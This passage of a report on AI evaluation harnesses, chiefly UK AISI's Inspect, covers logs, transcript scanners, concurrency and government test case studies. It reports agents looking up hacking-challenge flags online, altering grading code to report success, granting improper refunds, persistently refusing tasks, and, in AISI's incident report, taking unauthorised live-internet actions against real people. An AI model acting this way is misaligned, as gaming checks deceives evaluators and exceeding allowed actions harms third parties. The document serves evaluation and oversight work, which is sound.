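| `samples` | Each sample's input, target, messages, events, output and scores |
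| `log_updates` | Later changes to the log's labels and notes, with the author and reason |

An analyst should check the log's `status` first. If a run stopped halfway, the log contains only the samples that had finished, and those are probably the shorter and easier ones.

A sample's messages contain its conversation, while its events are a fuller record that includes each model call and any later change to the score.

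Recording every call can take up a lot of space because each request repeats the conversation so far. For n turns of equal length, the requests add up to (n + 1) / 2 times the length of the conversation, or about 200 times for an agent that takes 400 turns. Since version 0.3.206, Inspect has stored each repeated message only once and compressed the file more efficiently. UK AISI found that this made logs from typical agent benchmarks about ten times smaller, with greater reductions for longer tasks.

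Inspect's default log format, `.eval`, is a binary format that produces files about an eighth of the size of the older `.json` text format. A program can read one sample from an `.eval` file without loading the rest, which helps because logs can reach several gigabytes.

By default, Inspect saves the raw request and response only for the first few calls to each model and for calls that fail. These records are enough to spot a dropped temperature setting at the start of a run, but a tester who wants to check every request has to add `--log-model-api`.

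Evaluators can also correct scores in a log, for example if a grader had a bug. `edit_score()` changes the score, recalculates the metrics, and keeps the old value with the editor's name and reason. This record helps colleagues follow honest corrections, but it wouldn't prevent tampering, since anyone who can write to the file could presumably change the history too.

### From the results table to a single command

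The command `inspect view` opens the logs in a web browser. The main screen shows the run's metrics and a table with one row per sample. Clicking a row opens the sample, with separate tabs for messages, scoring and metadata. To find out why a model missed a flag, a tester can filter the table for incorrect answers, open one and scroll to the `bash` call where the attempt went wrong.

The table also helps users find faulty scorers, because it shows the answer the scorer extracted from each reply. UK AISI's *Log Viewer* gives the example of a scorer that treats "1,242" and "1242.00" as different numbers. A blank answer may mean the model wrote the right answer in a format the scorer didn't expect.

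If a test has several epochs, the tester can group all attempts at the same question. In UK AISI's example, a model failed a question in one epoch because it formatted a tool call incorrectly.

Another panel shows the git revision (the exact version of the repository's code), which an auditor needs alongside the run configuration file. Version 0.3.285, released on 25 October 2026, added a tab for recorded terminal sessions, according to UK AISI.

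To share results with people who don't have Inspect, a tester can turn a folder of logs into a static website:

```bash
inspect view bundle --log-dir logs --output-dir logs-www
```

The new folder contains the logs and the viewer, and most ordinary web servers can host it. Inspect adds a file that asks search engines not to index the site, but they look for this file only in the site's top folder. The file also doesn't stop anyone who has the link from viewing the logs, so a tester should assume that bundling a log publishes its questions and answers.

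The viewer is less convenient for comparing hundreds of runs. UK AISI's *Log Dataframes* describes functions that turn logs into tables for analysis in Python, with a row for each run, sample, message or event. A tester could use the message table to count how often each model called `submit`. Reading full samples from hundreds of long agent runs is slow, so it is better to start with the summaries Inspect stores for each sample.

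### Failures that were really refusals

AISI's experiment with 6,390 hacking attempts shows why the recorded messages matter. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* reports that the newest model from each of the two developers solved 55% of the exercises at least once in ten attempts. AISI's researchers then read some of the failed attempts and plotted the length of every transcript.

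About 30% of the transcripts from one model, which the researchers call B4, were roughly 800 messages long. In these, 95% of the model's messages were some version of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". B4 usually sent the refusal through the `submit` tool. The agent treated it as a wrong flag, so it let the model continue, and the model refused again. Over 710 attempts, B4 called `submit` about 60,000 times, an average of about 85 times per attempt.

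The scorer correctly marked these attempts as failures, since none produced the flag. But the pass rate no longer measured what AISI wanted to know. Leaving the refused attempts out of the total wouldn't fix this, just as it wouldn't for requests that a provider blocks. AISI didn't publish a repeat of the test with the refusals fixed, so the experiment leaves B4's ability unknown.

Inspect's `--log-refusals` option prints a warning when a model refuses. It would probably have missed most of B4's refusals, which arrived as ordinary tool calls.

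AISI also found from the token counts in the logs that two of the other developer's models had hardly reasoned at all, even though it had set their reasoning effort to "high".

### Failures caused by the test

Sometimes the fault is in the test. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, studied the airline section of the customer-service benchmark τ-bench. They used a different harness from Inspect, and had models read the logs to look for replies that the benchmark had wrongly marked as failures. After checking by hand, they found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks:

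- In nine, the answer key conflicted with the airline policy that the agent had to follow.
- In eight, the simulated customer had ambiguous instructions.
- In eight, there was an error in the database or the grading.

The measure was the chance that an agent succeeds at a task in all five attempts. The average across 13 models was 20.8% on all the tasks and 40.0% without the faulty tasks.

Kirgis and colleagues go a little too far in concluding that the benchmark had hidden about half of the agents' capability. The 25 faulty tasks make up half of the test, so the agents must have averaged about 1.6% on them. Removing half of a test nearly doubles any average if almost nobody passes the removed tasks. The result is good evidence that the old score was misleading, but only a rerun with the faulty tasks repaired could show how many of them the agents can solve. The search for faults also began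 with tasks that nearly every agent failed, so it was less likely to find faults that made a task too easy.

Logs can also show differences between models with similar scores. On 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer pressed the agent to break the airline's rules. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar overall scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in, for example by granting an improper refund.

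In other cases, a transcript shows that a score is too high. Kirgis and colleagues collected reports of agents that got the flags for hacking exercises from online blogs and agents that changed the grading code to report success.

Allaire and two AISI researchers are among the paper's authors and have an interest in promoting log analysis. The paper's examples come from several organisations, though, and its basic point is hard to dispute. The paper discusses the objection that a tester with a fixed budget might do better to pay for more samples. For B4, more samples would only have given a more precise estimate of a misleading pass rate.

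### Using a model to search transcripts

CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, warns that reading every transcript can take far too long, while spot checks may miss rare behaviour such as cheating. If a model cheats in 1% of its attempts, someone who reads 50 at random has a 61% chance of seeing no cheating (0.99⁵⁰).

AISI worked with Meridian Labs to build Inspect Scout, an open-source tool that searches transcripts automatically. CAISI contributed to its design, according to NIST, the US standards agency that CAISI is part of. UK AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* describes ready-made scanners for refusals, for missing commands, and for signs that a model knows it is being tested. An evaluator can also write a new one in a few lines:

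```python
@scanner(messages="all")
def gave_up():
    return llm_scanner(
        question="Did the agent stop trying before it found the flag?",
        answer="boolean",
    )
```

The command `scout scan gave_up.py -T ./logs --model openai/gpt-6-sol` then has the model answer that question for each transcript. According to UK AISI's *Scanners*, a scanner can also run during an evaluation, as each sample finishes. Scout saves its findings in a separate folder and leaves the original logs unchanged. `grep_scanner()` searches for fixed phrases without calling a model.

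The best accuracy figures for Scout come from Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*. They wanted to find refusals in hacking exercises and began by searching for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". This missed many refusals, because models word them in different ways. They then had a model sort each transcript into one of four groups:

- The agent made an earnest attempt.
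- It refused at first but made real progress later.
- It avoided the task without openly refusing.
- It refused persistently and never tried.

The scanner matched a researcher's labels on 99.0% of 400 samples. Its F1 score was 0.998 on the simpler question of whether the agent refused at all. F1 is 1 for a perfect scanner and falls when the scanner misses refusals or reports false ones.

These results are excellent, but refusals are an easy case because they are fairly obvious to a reader. Only one researcher labelled them. The researchers also refined the scanner after seeing its mistakes and retested it on the same samples, which can make a scanner look better than it is. The paper is unclear about which model did the scanning. It names GPT-5 in one sentence and Claude Sonnet 4 in the next. Dubois and colleagues treat the best method for detecting subtler behaviour, such as awareness of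 being tested, as an open question.

Scanners also make mistakes. An early version of the refusal scanner sometimes continued the hacking exercise instead of judging it. Other scanners report things that aren't in the transcript, so Scout prompts the model to explain its answer and cite the relevant messages, which a person can check.

Researchers have not settled how much text to give a scanner at once. AISI's researchers got more reliable results in the B4 study by scanning one message at a time. Dubois and colleagues used whole transcripts, because an agent may refuse in its third message but comply in its tenth.

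### What the older harnesses save

lm-eval saves only the overall results unless the user adds `--log_samples`. It then also writes a record for each sample, with the text it sent to the model, the raw reply and the score. For a test that compares probabilities, the "reply" is a set of log-likelihoods. The record for the algebra question would contain four numbers and no reasoning that could explain a wrong answer.

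HELM routinely saves its requests and responses and has a web interface for browsing them. Stanford CRFM also published the raw prompts and responses behind the original HELM paper. On its leaderboard sites, readers can go from a model's score to the individual questions and replies, so they can check a result without running anything or asking permission.

Inspect's static sites can do much the same, but each tester must decide whether to publish one. Full release was easier for HELM, which mostly used public datasets. AISI's private hacking exercises would lose much of their value if the answers were online.

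OpenAI Evals writes a log with one event per line. For the algebra question, one event would contain the prompt and the reply, and another would record the expected answer, "B", and whether the reply matched it. The log resembles Inspect's list of events, but its standard events don't cover the commands an agent runs inside a completion function. By default, Evals saves the log in a temporary folder, which many computers clear when they restart, so anyone who wants to keep it needs to save it elsewhere.

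### Running many samples at once

A program that calls a model through an API spends most of its time waiting for replies. If each reply takes 20 seconds, 1,000 questions sent one at a time take over five and a half hours, but under four minutes with 100 requests in progress at once.

Inspect runs samples in parallel using asynchronous code, which starts other work while it waits for a reply. UK AISI's *Parallelism* warns that one badly written tool can undo the benefit. If a custom tool fetches a web page with an ordinary blocking call, every other sample has to wait until the page arrives.

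The main limit on speed is usually the number of requests the provider will accept. UK AISI's *Model Concurrency* describes how Inspect finds this limit automatically:

1. Inspect starts with up to 20 simultaneous requests to a model.
2. While the provider keeps up, it doubles the number, to 40 and then 80, up to a default maximum of 100.
3. If the provider complains about the rate, Inspect cuts the number by a fifth, for example from 80 to 64. It then waits at least 15 seconds before it cuts again.
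4. After that, it increases the number by about 5% at a time.

When the provider has a server fault, Inspect temporarily stops increasing the number of requests it sends but doesn't reduce it, since sending fewer wouldn't fix the fault. Inspect logs each change so a tester can later see why a run was slow.

Agents also need containers, which Inspect limits separately. An agent alternates between waiting for the model and running commands, so UK AISI recommends allowing more samples to run at once than there are model connections. Otherwise, connections would sit idle while commands run.

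When a request fails for a temporary reason, Inspect tries again after three seconds and then doubles the wait each time. The tenth wait is about 25 minutes, and later ones are 30 minutes each. By default, Inspect retries without limit. This helps an overnight run continue after a short outage, but a run could also appear stuck for hours. The evaluator can limit the retries with `--max-retries` or `--timeout`.

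Inspect can also cache replies and reuse them for identical requests, which UK AISI recommends to save time and money. If a test repeats each question, reusing the same reply every time would make the model look perfectly consistent, so by default Inspect caches replies separately for each repeat, or epoch.

### Batching on a local GPU

For local models, lm-eval groups requests into batches because a graphics processor (GPU) works most efficiently on many texts at once. The GPU's memory, rather than a provider's rules, limits the batch size, and a batch that is too large crashes the run. With `--batch_size auto`, lm-eval looks for the largest size that fits.

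The texts in a batch also have to be the same length, so the program pads the shorter ones. If a prompt of 100 tokens shares a batch with one of 1,000, the GPU processes 2,000 positions, 900 of which are padding. lm-eval reduces this waste by sorting requests by length, longest first. A run that is going to exhaust the memory therefore does so in the first few minutes.

Sorting works well for exam questions because lm-eval has all the requests in advance, but not for agents, because the length of an agent's next request is unknown until the previous command has finished. When Inspect tests a local model through vLLM, it sends many requests and leaves the batching to the vLLM server, which can add new requests to a running batch.

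### Resuming a run that stopped

A large test may run for days, so errors are likely. By default, an error in one sample stops an Inspect run. The evaluator can instead set a threshold, such as `--fail-on-error=0.1`, which fails the run only if more than 10% of the samples have errors. The threshold should be low, because errors are rarely random. If long attempts are more likely to crash a container, the samples that remain will be easier than the full test.

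According to UK AISI's *Handling Errors*, when Inspect catches an error, the log contains every sample that had finished. If the whole program crashes instead, the log's status remains "started" and the most recent samples may be missing. UK AISI's *inspect log* lists a `recover` command that rebuilds such a log from a temporary database.

The command `inspect eval-retry` runs the unfinished samples and reuses the completed ones. Rerunning even one agent sample can be expensive, so Inspect can also save checkpoints partway through a sample if the evaluator turns them on before the run starts. According to UK AISI's *inspect eval-retry*, the default interval is 500,000 tokens, so an agent that crashed after 2.4 million tokens could resume from 2 million.

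For several tests and models, an eval set automates all this:

```bash
inspect eval-set algebra.py ctf.py \
  --model openai/gpt-6-luna,anthropic/claude-sonnet-5-5 \
  --log-dir logs-november
```

The command runs both tasks on both models, for four runs in total. If the computer shuts down overnight, the evaluator enters the same command again. Inspect looks in `logs-november`, skips the runs that finished and continues the others. If the evaluator adds a third model to the command, Inspect runs only the two new combinations. Inspect tracks progress using the logs in the folder instead of a separate database, so each eval set should have its own folder.

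This system has a few traps, some of which UK AISI's *Eval Sets* describes:

- **Shuffled questions.** Inspect matches old samples to new ones by their labels. If the dataset has no labels of its own, Inspect numbers the questions in order, so question 7 may be a different question after a shuffle. Inspect notices if its own shuffle function caused this, but not if other code did.
- **Too many samples at once.** If all 100 samples of a test run at the same time, a crash halfway through may leave almost none of them finished.
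- **Deleted logs.** Inspect retries a failed task up to ten times and removes the failed logs once it succeeds. An auditor might want those logs, and `--no-retry-cleanup` keeps them.

Retries can also be unfair. An agent that causes an error by filling its container's disk gets a second attempt, while one that submits the wrong flag doesn't. A report should therefore state how many samples were retried.

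The older harnesses can also resume runs, but with less detail. lm-eval can save model responses in a database with `--use_cache`, so a second run can reuse them. HELM caches its requests in a similar way and can skip completed runs. OpenAI Evals keeps a list of finished tests when it runs a set of them, but a test that stops in the middle has to start again, which wastes much more work in a long agent test than in a short exam.

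### The costs of keeping everything

Storage is the easiest overhead to reduce. Besides removing repeated messages, a recent version of Inspect uploads only new samples when it updates a log in Amazon's cloud storage, according to UK AISI. Earlier versions uploaded the whole file each time.

Sensitive content is harder to deal with. A log from a hacking test can include the answers, the private prompts and a working method of attack. When AISI published its study of the 6,390 attempts, it hid the models' names, invented its example tasks and withheld the exact system prompt in case releasing it made future tests less valid. Outsiders can't check AISI's conclusions against the transcripts.

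Kirgis and colleagues propose removing sensitive details and giving independent evaluators controlled access to the rest. Controlled access seems more useful for safety tests. They point out that nobody can judge whether an agent cheated without seeing its full instructions, which are often what testers most want to remove.

Reading takes the most work. Many of AISI's transcripts were over 10,000 words long. At 250 words a minute, reading 6,390 transcripts of that length would take 4,260 hours, or more than two years of full-time work. Automated scanning is faster, but AISI paid about £300 to check 90 failed attempts for ten statements, one message at a time. At that rate, scanning all 6,390 transcripts would cost about £21,300, though the actual cost would be lower because successful attempts tend to be much shorter.

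## Which design choices suited government testing

AISI built Inspect for its own testing, so the tests that AISI and other evaluators have run with it are the best evidence of how well the design works.

### What AISI needed from a harness

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) often has little time to test a model. It says that by early 2024 it had already tested an unreleased frontier model. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which AISI published that October, describes three levels of testing. Automated tests take a few days to run, or one to two weeks including checks and a report. If they turn up something worrying, staff spend another week or two tuning prompts and agents by hand. The most serious cases require several weeks of work by outside experts and sometimes trials with human volunteers.

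To save time, AISI staff write and review the tests and draft the report before they get access to the model, leaving only details such as the final prompts and settings for later. The tests therefore have to work on a model that nobody at AISI has used.

The models also come from several companies. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have all worked with UK AISI, which had tested more than 30 advanced models by December 2025. It says it can run several testing exercises at once, and its tests range from written questions to hacking exercises.

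Much of this work is secret, because AISI handles unreleased products and questions about weapons. It gives each company and each exercise a code name and limits access to named staff. It also wants developers to guarantee that they won't log its questions, but no harness can enforce that when the model runs on the developer's computers.

Finally, the results have to withstand scrutiny. AISI sends them to developers, who know their models better than AISI does, and the government may base policy on them.

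### Five public models in May 2024

UK AISI's first published results covered five models, which it identified only by colour. Staff developed and ran the tests in Inspect, according to *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI*.

| Area | Tests | Main result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cyber | 83 hacking exercises for school pupils, 12 for university students and 10 private ones, with three attempts at each | The best models solved over half of the school exercises but struggled with the university ones |
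| Chemistry and biology | More than 600 private questions with written answers | Most models did about as well as human experts, who had web search and up to an hour per question |
| Agents | Software tasks that take an expert under an hour, and others that take up to 20 hours | Two models completed 20–40% of the short tasks, and none completed a long one |
| Safeguards | Harmful questions, with and without a jailbreak | With a jailbreak, all four models shown complied at least once in five attempts on almost every question |

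AISI checked several of these results for obvious faults. Its grading model accepted fewer than 1% of the replies that human experts had marked incorrect. The grader was less reliable on partly correct answers, and Cohen's kappa was 0.52 between the grader and humans, compared with 0.8 between humans. AISI also ran its agent on the public GAIA benchmark to see whether a weak scaffold was lowering the models' scores. The agent scored 25%, compared with 32% for the best published agent, so a better scaffold might have raised the scores somewhat.

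AISI's check for memorisation was weak because it included only ten private hacking exercises. The models did about as well on these as on the public ones, which AISI took as a sign that they hadn't memorised published solutions. But if a model solves five of ten exercises, the standard error is about 17 percentage points, so memorisation could have made a sizeable difference without being detected.

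AISI ran this exercise in April 2024, five months after Inspect's code repository began, which is good evidence that one framework could cover all four areas quickly. However, about half of the work didn't need a new framework. The chemistry and biology questions were single prompts with model-graded answers, which OpenAI Evals could already handle, and a completion function could have added the jailbreaks. Only the hacking and software tasks needed an agent loop, tools and a container.

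### OpenAI's o1 before its release

In late 2024 AISI and its US counterpart, which later became CAISI, tested OpenAI's o1 model together. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) found that the early version they received had trouble calling tools and formatting its output. They responded in stages:

1. Staff ran early versions of the tests on a separate set of practice tasks and read the results.
2. They changed the prompts and test environments to fix the problems they found.
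3. They ran the full tests and saw that some problems remained.
4. They went back to the practice tasks, made further changes and ran everything again.

The practice tasks kept the staff from tuning the agent on the same exercises they would use to measure it.

US AISI tested o1 and comparison models on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges from professional-level competitions. It changed the benchmark's public code to use agents based on Inspect and fixed bugs in some challenges. Each model had ten attempts at each challenge, with up to 100 messages per attempt. o1 solved 45% of the challenges at least once, and the best comparison model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 35%, with standard errors of about eight percentage points. Experts from US AISI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency CISA then read transcripts and commented on how realistic the challenges were.

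UK AISI used 47 challenges, 32 of them private. On tasks suited to a technical person with no security training, o1 solved 79% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 90%. The two institutes used similar agents, but o1 came first on one set of challenges and second on the other. Neither gap is large compared with the uncertainty, so the models were probably about equally good, though a minister who saw only one result could easily have concluded otherwise.

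The published report also contains a kind of mistake that no harness can prevent. It gives o1's score on the next difficulty level as 46% in the summary but 36% in the detailed results, and readers can't tell which is right without the logs.

UK AISI said it didn't have time to find the upper limit of o1's capabilities. It had tried only one type of agent and hadn't specialised it for individual tasks.

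### GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI has since used Inspect to compare Chinese and American models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) has a date of 8 July, about three weeks after the Chinese company Z.ai released the model. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and reached the American models through cloud APIs. For tests that required an agent, it used Inspect's built-in ReAct agent. These were some of the scores, in per cent:

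| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ExploitBench (attacks on a browser component) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive (hacking challenges) | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |

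For most of these tests, CAISI limited each attempt by a weighted count of tokens. Tokens the model writes count in full. New text it reads counts at 23%, and all the text it reads, including repeats, adds another 2%. Suppose an agent writes 200,000 tokens and reads 10 million, of which 400,000 are new. Its total is 200,000 + 92,000 + 200,000 = 492,000, just under the 500,000 that CAISI allowed on SWE-bench Verified, whereas an unweighted count with the same limit would have stopped the agent much earlier.

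CAISI also used ExploitBench to test safeguards. It measured ability with the American companies' outer filters switched off, then measured refusals with the publicly available versions. GLM-5.2 never refused on the ten tasks used to measure refusals. Using one exercise for both purposes is convenient because the tester can keep the same task and change the model's configuration.

CAISI had to reimplement ExploitBench for Inspect, though, and tune the ReAct agent to match the public version closely. So even with Inspect, details of a benchmark can get lost when someone copies it to a new codebase.

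In an earlier evaluation, CAISI (2026) disagreed with DeepSeek about how well its V4 Pro model performed. DeepSeek's own figures suggested that the model matched American models released about two months earlier, but CAISI found that it performed more like GPT-5, which was eight months old. To make its finding hard to dismiss, CAISI committed to its list of benchmarks in advance and used the same agents and token budgets for every model. It also reproduced DeepSeek's score on the GPQA science questions, which showed that it was running the model properly.

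Inspect made the last of these easier. The disagreement seems to come mainly from the choice of benchmarks. V4 Pro scored 90% on GPQA, close to GPT-5.5's 96%, but only 44% on PortBench, where GPT-5.5 scored 78%. PortBench isn't public, so developers couldn't have trained their models on it.

### Which choices helped and which were only used

The exercises give much better evidence for some parts of the design than for others.

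| Need | Design choice | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models from several companies | One interface for all providers | Used: CAISI ran the same agent on its own servers and through APIs |
| Little time with an unfamiliar model | Solvers separate from tests | Probably helped: the institutes repaired o1's agent and kept the tasks |
| Very different kinds of test | One task format | Used: AISI ran all four areas in Inspect |
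| Dangerous code | Inspect outside the sandbox | Used: several evaluators adopted the sandboxes |
| Secret questions | Private packages and local logs | Weak: AISI has private tests, but nothing measures whether the design prevented leaks |
| Results that withstand scrutiny | Full transcripts | Helped: testers found errors that the scores had hidden |

Among Inspect's design choices, transcripts have the strongest evidence of usefulness in government testing. CAISI searched its Cybench transcripts and found three instances in which GPT-5 solved a challenge by looking up the answer online, and one in which o3 did. Under scoring alone, these would have counted as successful hacks. AISI similarly found that many of one model's failures were refusals. However, Kirgis and colleagues found comparable faults in logs from a different harness, so the benefit comes from keeping full transcripts. Inspect's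 contribution is to keep them by default and make them easy to read.

The repair of o1's agent is a good example of why separate solvers are useful, but nobody measured the time saved. The same changes might have been just as quick in another harness with a well-organised agent.

UK AISI reports that it helped CAISI, METR and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, adopt its sandboxing plugins. Adoption by three experienced evaluators suggests that the plugins were at least good enough for serious work, though it doesn't show that they prevented any damage.

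Inspect tests also seem harder to modify than the framework's designers intended. Arcadia Impact, the charity that maintains Inspect Evals, asked users for feedback in September 2025 and received detailed responses from six AISI staff and two at CAISI. According to Arcadia Impact (2025), users often had to edit a test's source code to change its scorer, solver or sandbox. Some tests crashed, and others ran with badly configured tools without reporting an error. An update to a Hugging Face library stopped some tests from working. Users didn't fully trust the tests, so they repeated the quality checks themselves.

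Arcadia was asking for money at the time and had a reason to stress the problems, but the admission is more credible because it was describing its own product. Most of the faults are in individual tests rather than in Inspect. Composable parts only help if a test's author uses them well, and Arcadia notes that benchmark authors rarely wrote with pre-deployment testing in mind.

### Apollo Research, METR and Shanghai AI Lab

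Other organisations' decisions are a useful check, because they had alternatives and no duty to support AISI's software.

Apollo Research had its own lightweight framework, on which it had run tens of thousands of samples. Apollo Research's *Apollo Is Adopting Inspect* (2024) describes a three-month trial of Inspect, after which the company decided to retire its framework and build all new tests in Inspect. It listed several drawbacks:

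- Inspect put less emphasis on type safety, which means catching errors such as passing text where a function expects a number.
- A general tool is more complicated than one built for a single team, and the extra complexity can make faults harder to find.
- New features might take longer, since Apollo would depend on someone else's priorities.
- Moving the existing tests could take weeks and introduce new bugs.

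Apollo ran into issues during the trial but judged that none was a fundamental obstacle. It thought the design was flexible enough for its future tests, and it expected AISI to add features, such as secure sandboxes, that would have taken Apollo months to build.

The trial makes this the best of the three cases, but several of Apollo's reasons have little to do with the design. Apollo wanted to share tests without rewriting them for each partner, and it expected other evaluators to settle on Inspect too. It was also impressed by Allaire's team, which often added features by the morning after Apollo requested them. Apollo might also have chosen a less elegant framework with the same team and government backing. It expected the benefits of switching to outweigh the effort but gave no measurements.

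METR gave up a more specialised tool, Vivaria, in favour of Inspect. Vivaria is a web application for running agents, with a database of results, user accounts, and a way to tag and comment on points in an agent's run. METR's *Vivaria* page now recommends Inspect for new projects and says METR is moving its own work there. The page gives no reasons, so we can't tell from it which features mattered. The choice is still significant because METR has so much experience testing agents and had designed Vivaria for exactly that purpose. METR still needs other software alongside Inspect, including its Hawk platform.

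For its July 2025 risk report, Shanghai AI Lab tested 18 models with two harnesses. It ran nine benchmarks of coding, reasoning, mathematics, knowledge and instruction following in OpenCompass, always with the default settings, and reused any results already on the OpenCompass leaderboard. It ran two agent benchmarks in Inspect, using the built-in ReAct agent and a limit of 75 messages.

The lab could save work by reusing published scores only because OpenCompass has standard settings that everyone can follow. It had much less to reuse for agent evaluations, which needed tools, limits and a separate container for every sample. Apollo and METR both had to choose a single framework for work that was mostly about agents, but the Shanghai case suggests that an evaluator with more varied work can use more than one.

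### The case for fixed conditions

HELM and lm-eval have an important advantage over Inspect for public comparison, because a researcher can depart from HELM's fixed conditions or lm-eval's default settings only deliberately.

This matters because evaluators have reasons to skew their results. Biderman and colleagues describe evaluations as advertisements, and note the pressure on developers to choose favourable benchmarks and prompts and to report a single lucky run. A flexible harness gives testers more ways to do this deliberately, and more ways to make honest mistakes.

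CAISI's results show that a tester's choices can affect a model's score. Its SWE-bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', which it attributes to differences in the system prompt, scaffold and token budget. Readers therefore can't directly compare CAISI's 81% for GPT-5.5 with another evaluator's figure for a rival model. In the GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai for the mathematics tests, and the scores were 5–10% lower without it. Prompts can therefore still affect the scores of models that reason before they answer.

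CAISI dealt with the problem by setting its own fixed conditions. Evaluators using Inspect have to choose to do this, whereas HELM fixes the conditions by default. HELM would have been the better starting point for a government that mainly wanted to publish a ranking of models by exam score.

AISI, by contrast, mainly wants to know how much harm a determined person could do with a model, and tests under fixed conditions can fail to show this. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* summarises research from 2026 in which raising the compute limit changed models' measured abilities and how fast frontier models seemed to be improving. A harness that held every model to the limits of 2024 would have produced comparable but misleading results. For AISI's purpose, the freedom to change the agent and its budget is worth the loss of comparability, provided testers report which agent and budget they used.

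### Could AISI have extended an existing harness?

OpenAI Evals was the most realistic candidate. It already had solvers and task states, which Inspect borrowed, and its MIT licence would have allowed AISI to copy and change the code. But AISI would have had to add containers, limits and standard agents, and maintain its own version because OpenAI didn't accept contributions with custom code. Relying on OpenAI for the main version would also have been awkward for a body that tests OpenAI's models.

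To make lm-eval or HELM record and limit each step an agent takes, AISI would have had to replace the part that handles requests, and handling requests is much of what a harness does. The remaining benefit of building on them would have been their large stock of ready-made benchmarks.

Starting afresh meant rewriting those benchmarks for Inspect and paying someone to maintain them. In *Announcing Inspect Evals*, Allaire complained in November 2024 that organisations kept separate implementations of the same benchmarks and duplicated each other's work. A new framework initially adds to this duplication. Maintenance has also been hard to fund. In autumn 2025, Arcadia Impact asked AISI to pay for the equivalent of three full-time staff and received enough for 1.2.

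A new framework was probably the right choice for testing agents. OpenAI Evals now appears dormant and HELM is in maintenance mode, so if AISI had extended either one, it would now be maintaining most of the code itself. The case is weaker for ordinary question sets, because AISI could have run those in lm-eval and used Inspect for the rest, much as Shanghai AI Lab did with OpenCompass. Maintaining two systems and training staff on both may have been more work than rewriting the benchmarks, though nobody seems to have compared the two.

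### What a harness can't fix

Even a perfectly run test supports only limited conclusions. As *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) points out, completing a task shows that a model can do at least that much. The model may be able to do more with a better agent, and its success may not carry over to a different setting. Both AISI's May 2024 results and the joint report on o1 therefore state that their findings don't establish whether a model is safe.

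The task itself can also be flawed. In July 2026, AISI reported that it found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. A harness records this behaviour, but someone has to decide what counts as cheating and look for it.

A more serious failure came to light later that month. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a hacking exercise run 122 times with several models. In ten of the runs, agents took unauthorised action on the live internet against real people and organisations. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm. No agent escaped from its virtual machine, so the sandbox worked as intended. The agents could reach the internet because AISI had deliberately given them open access, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions made the task appear impossible within the rules.

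General security monitoring detected the unusual traffic, and staff used the transcripts to work out what had happened. But UK AISI had no dedicated live monitoring for the exercise. Inspect can check each tool call before running it, but only against rules that a tester has thought to write. AISI is now adding live monitoring that can block an agent's actions, tighter limits on internet access, and checks that every task can be solved within its rules.
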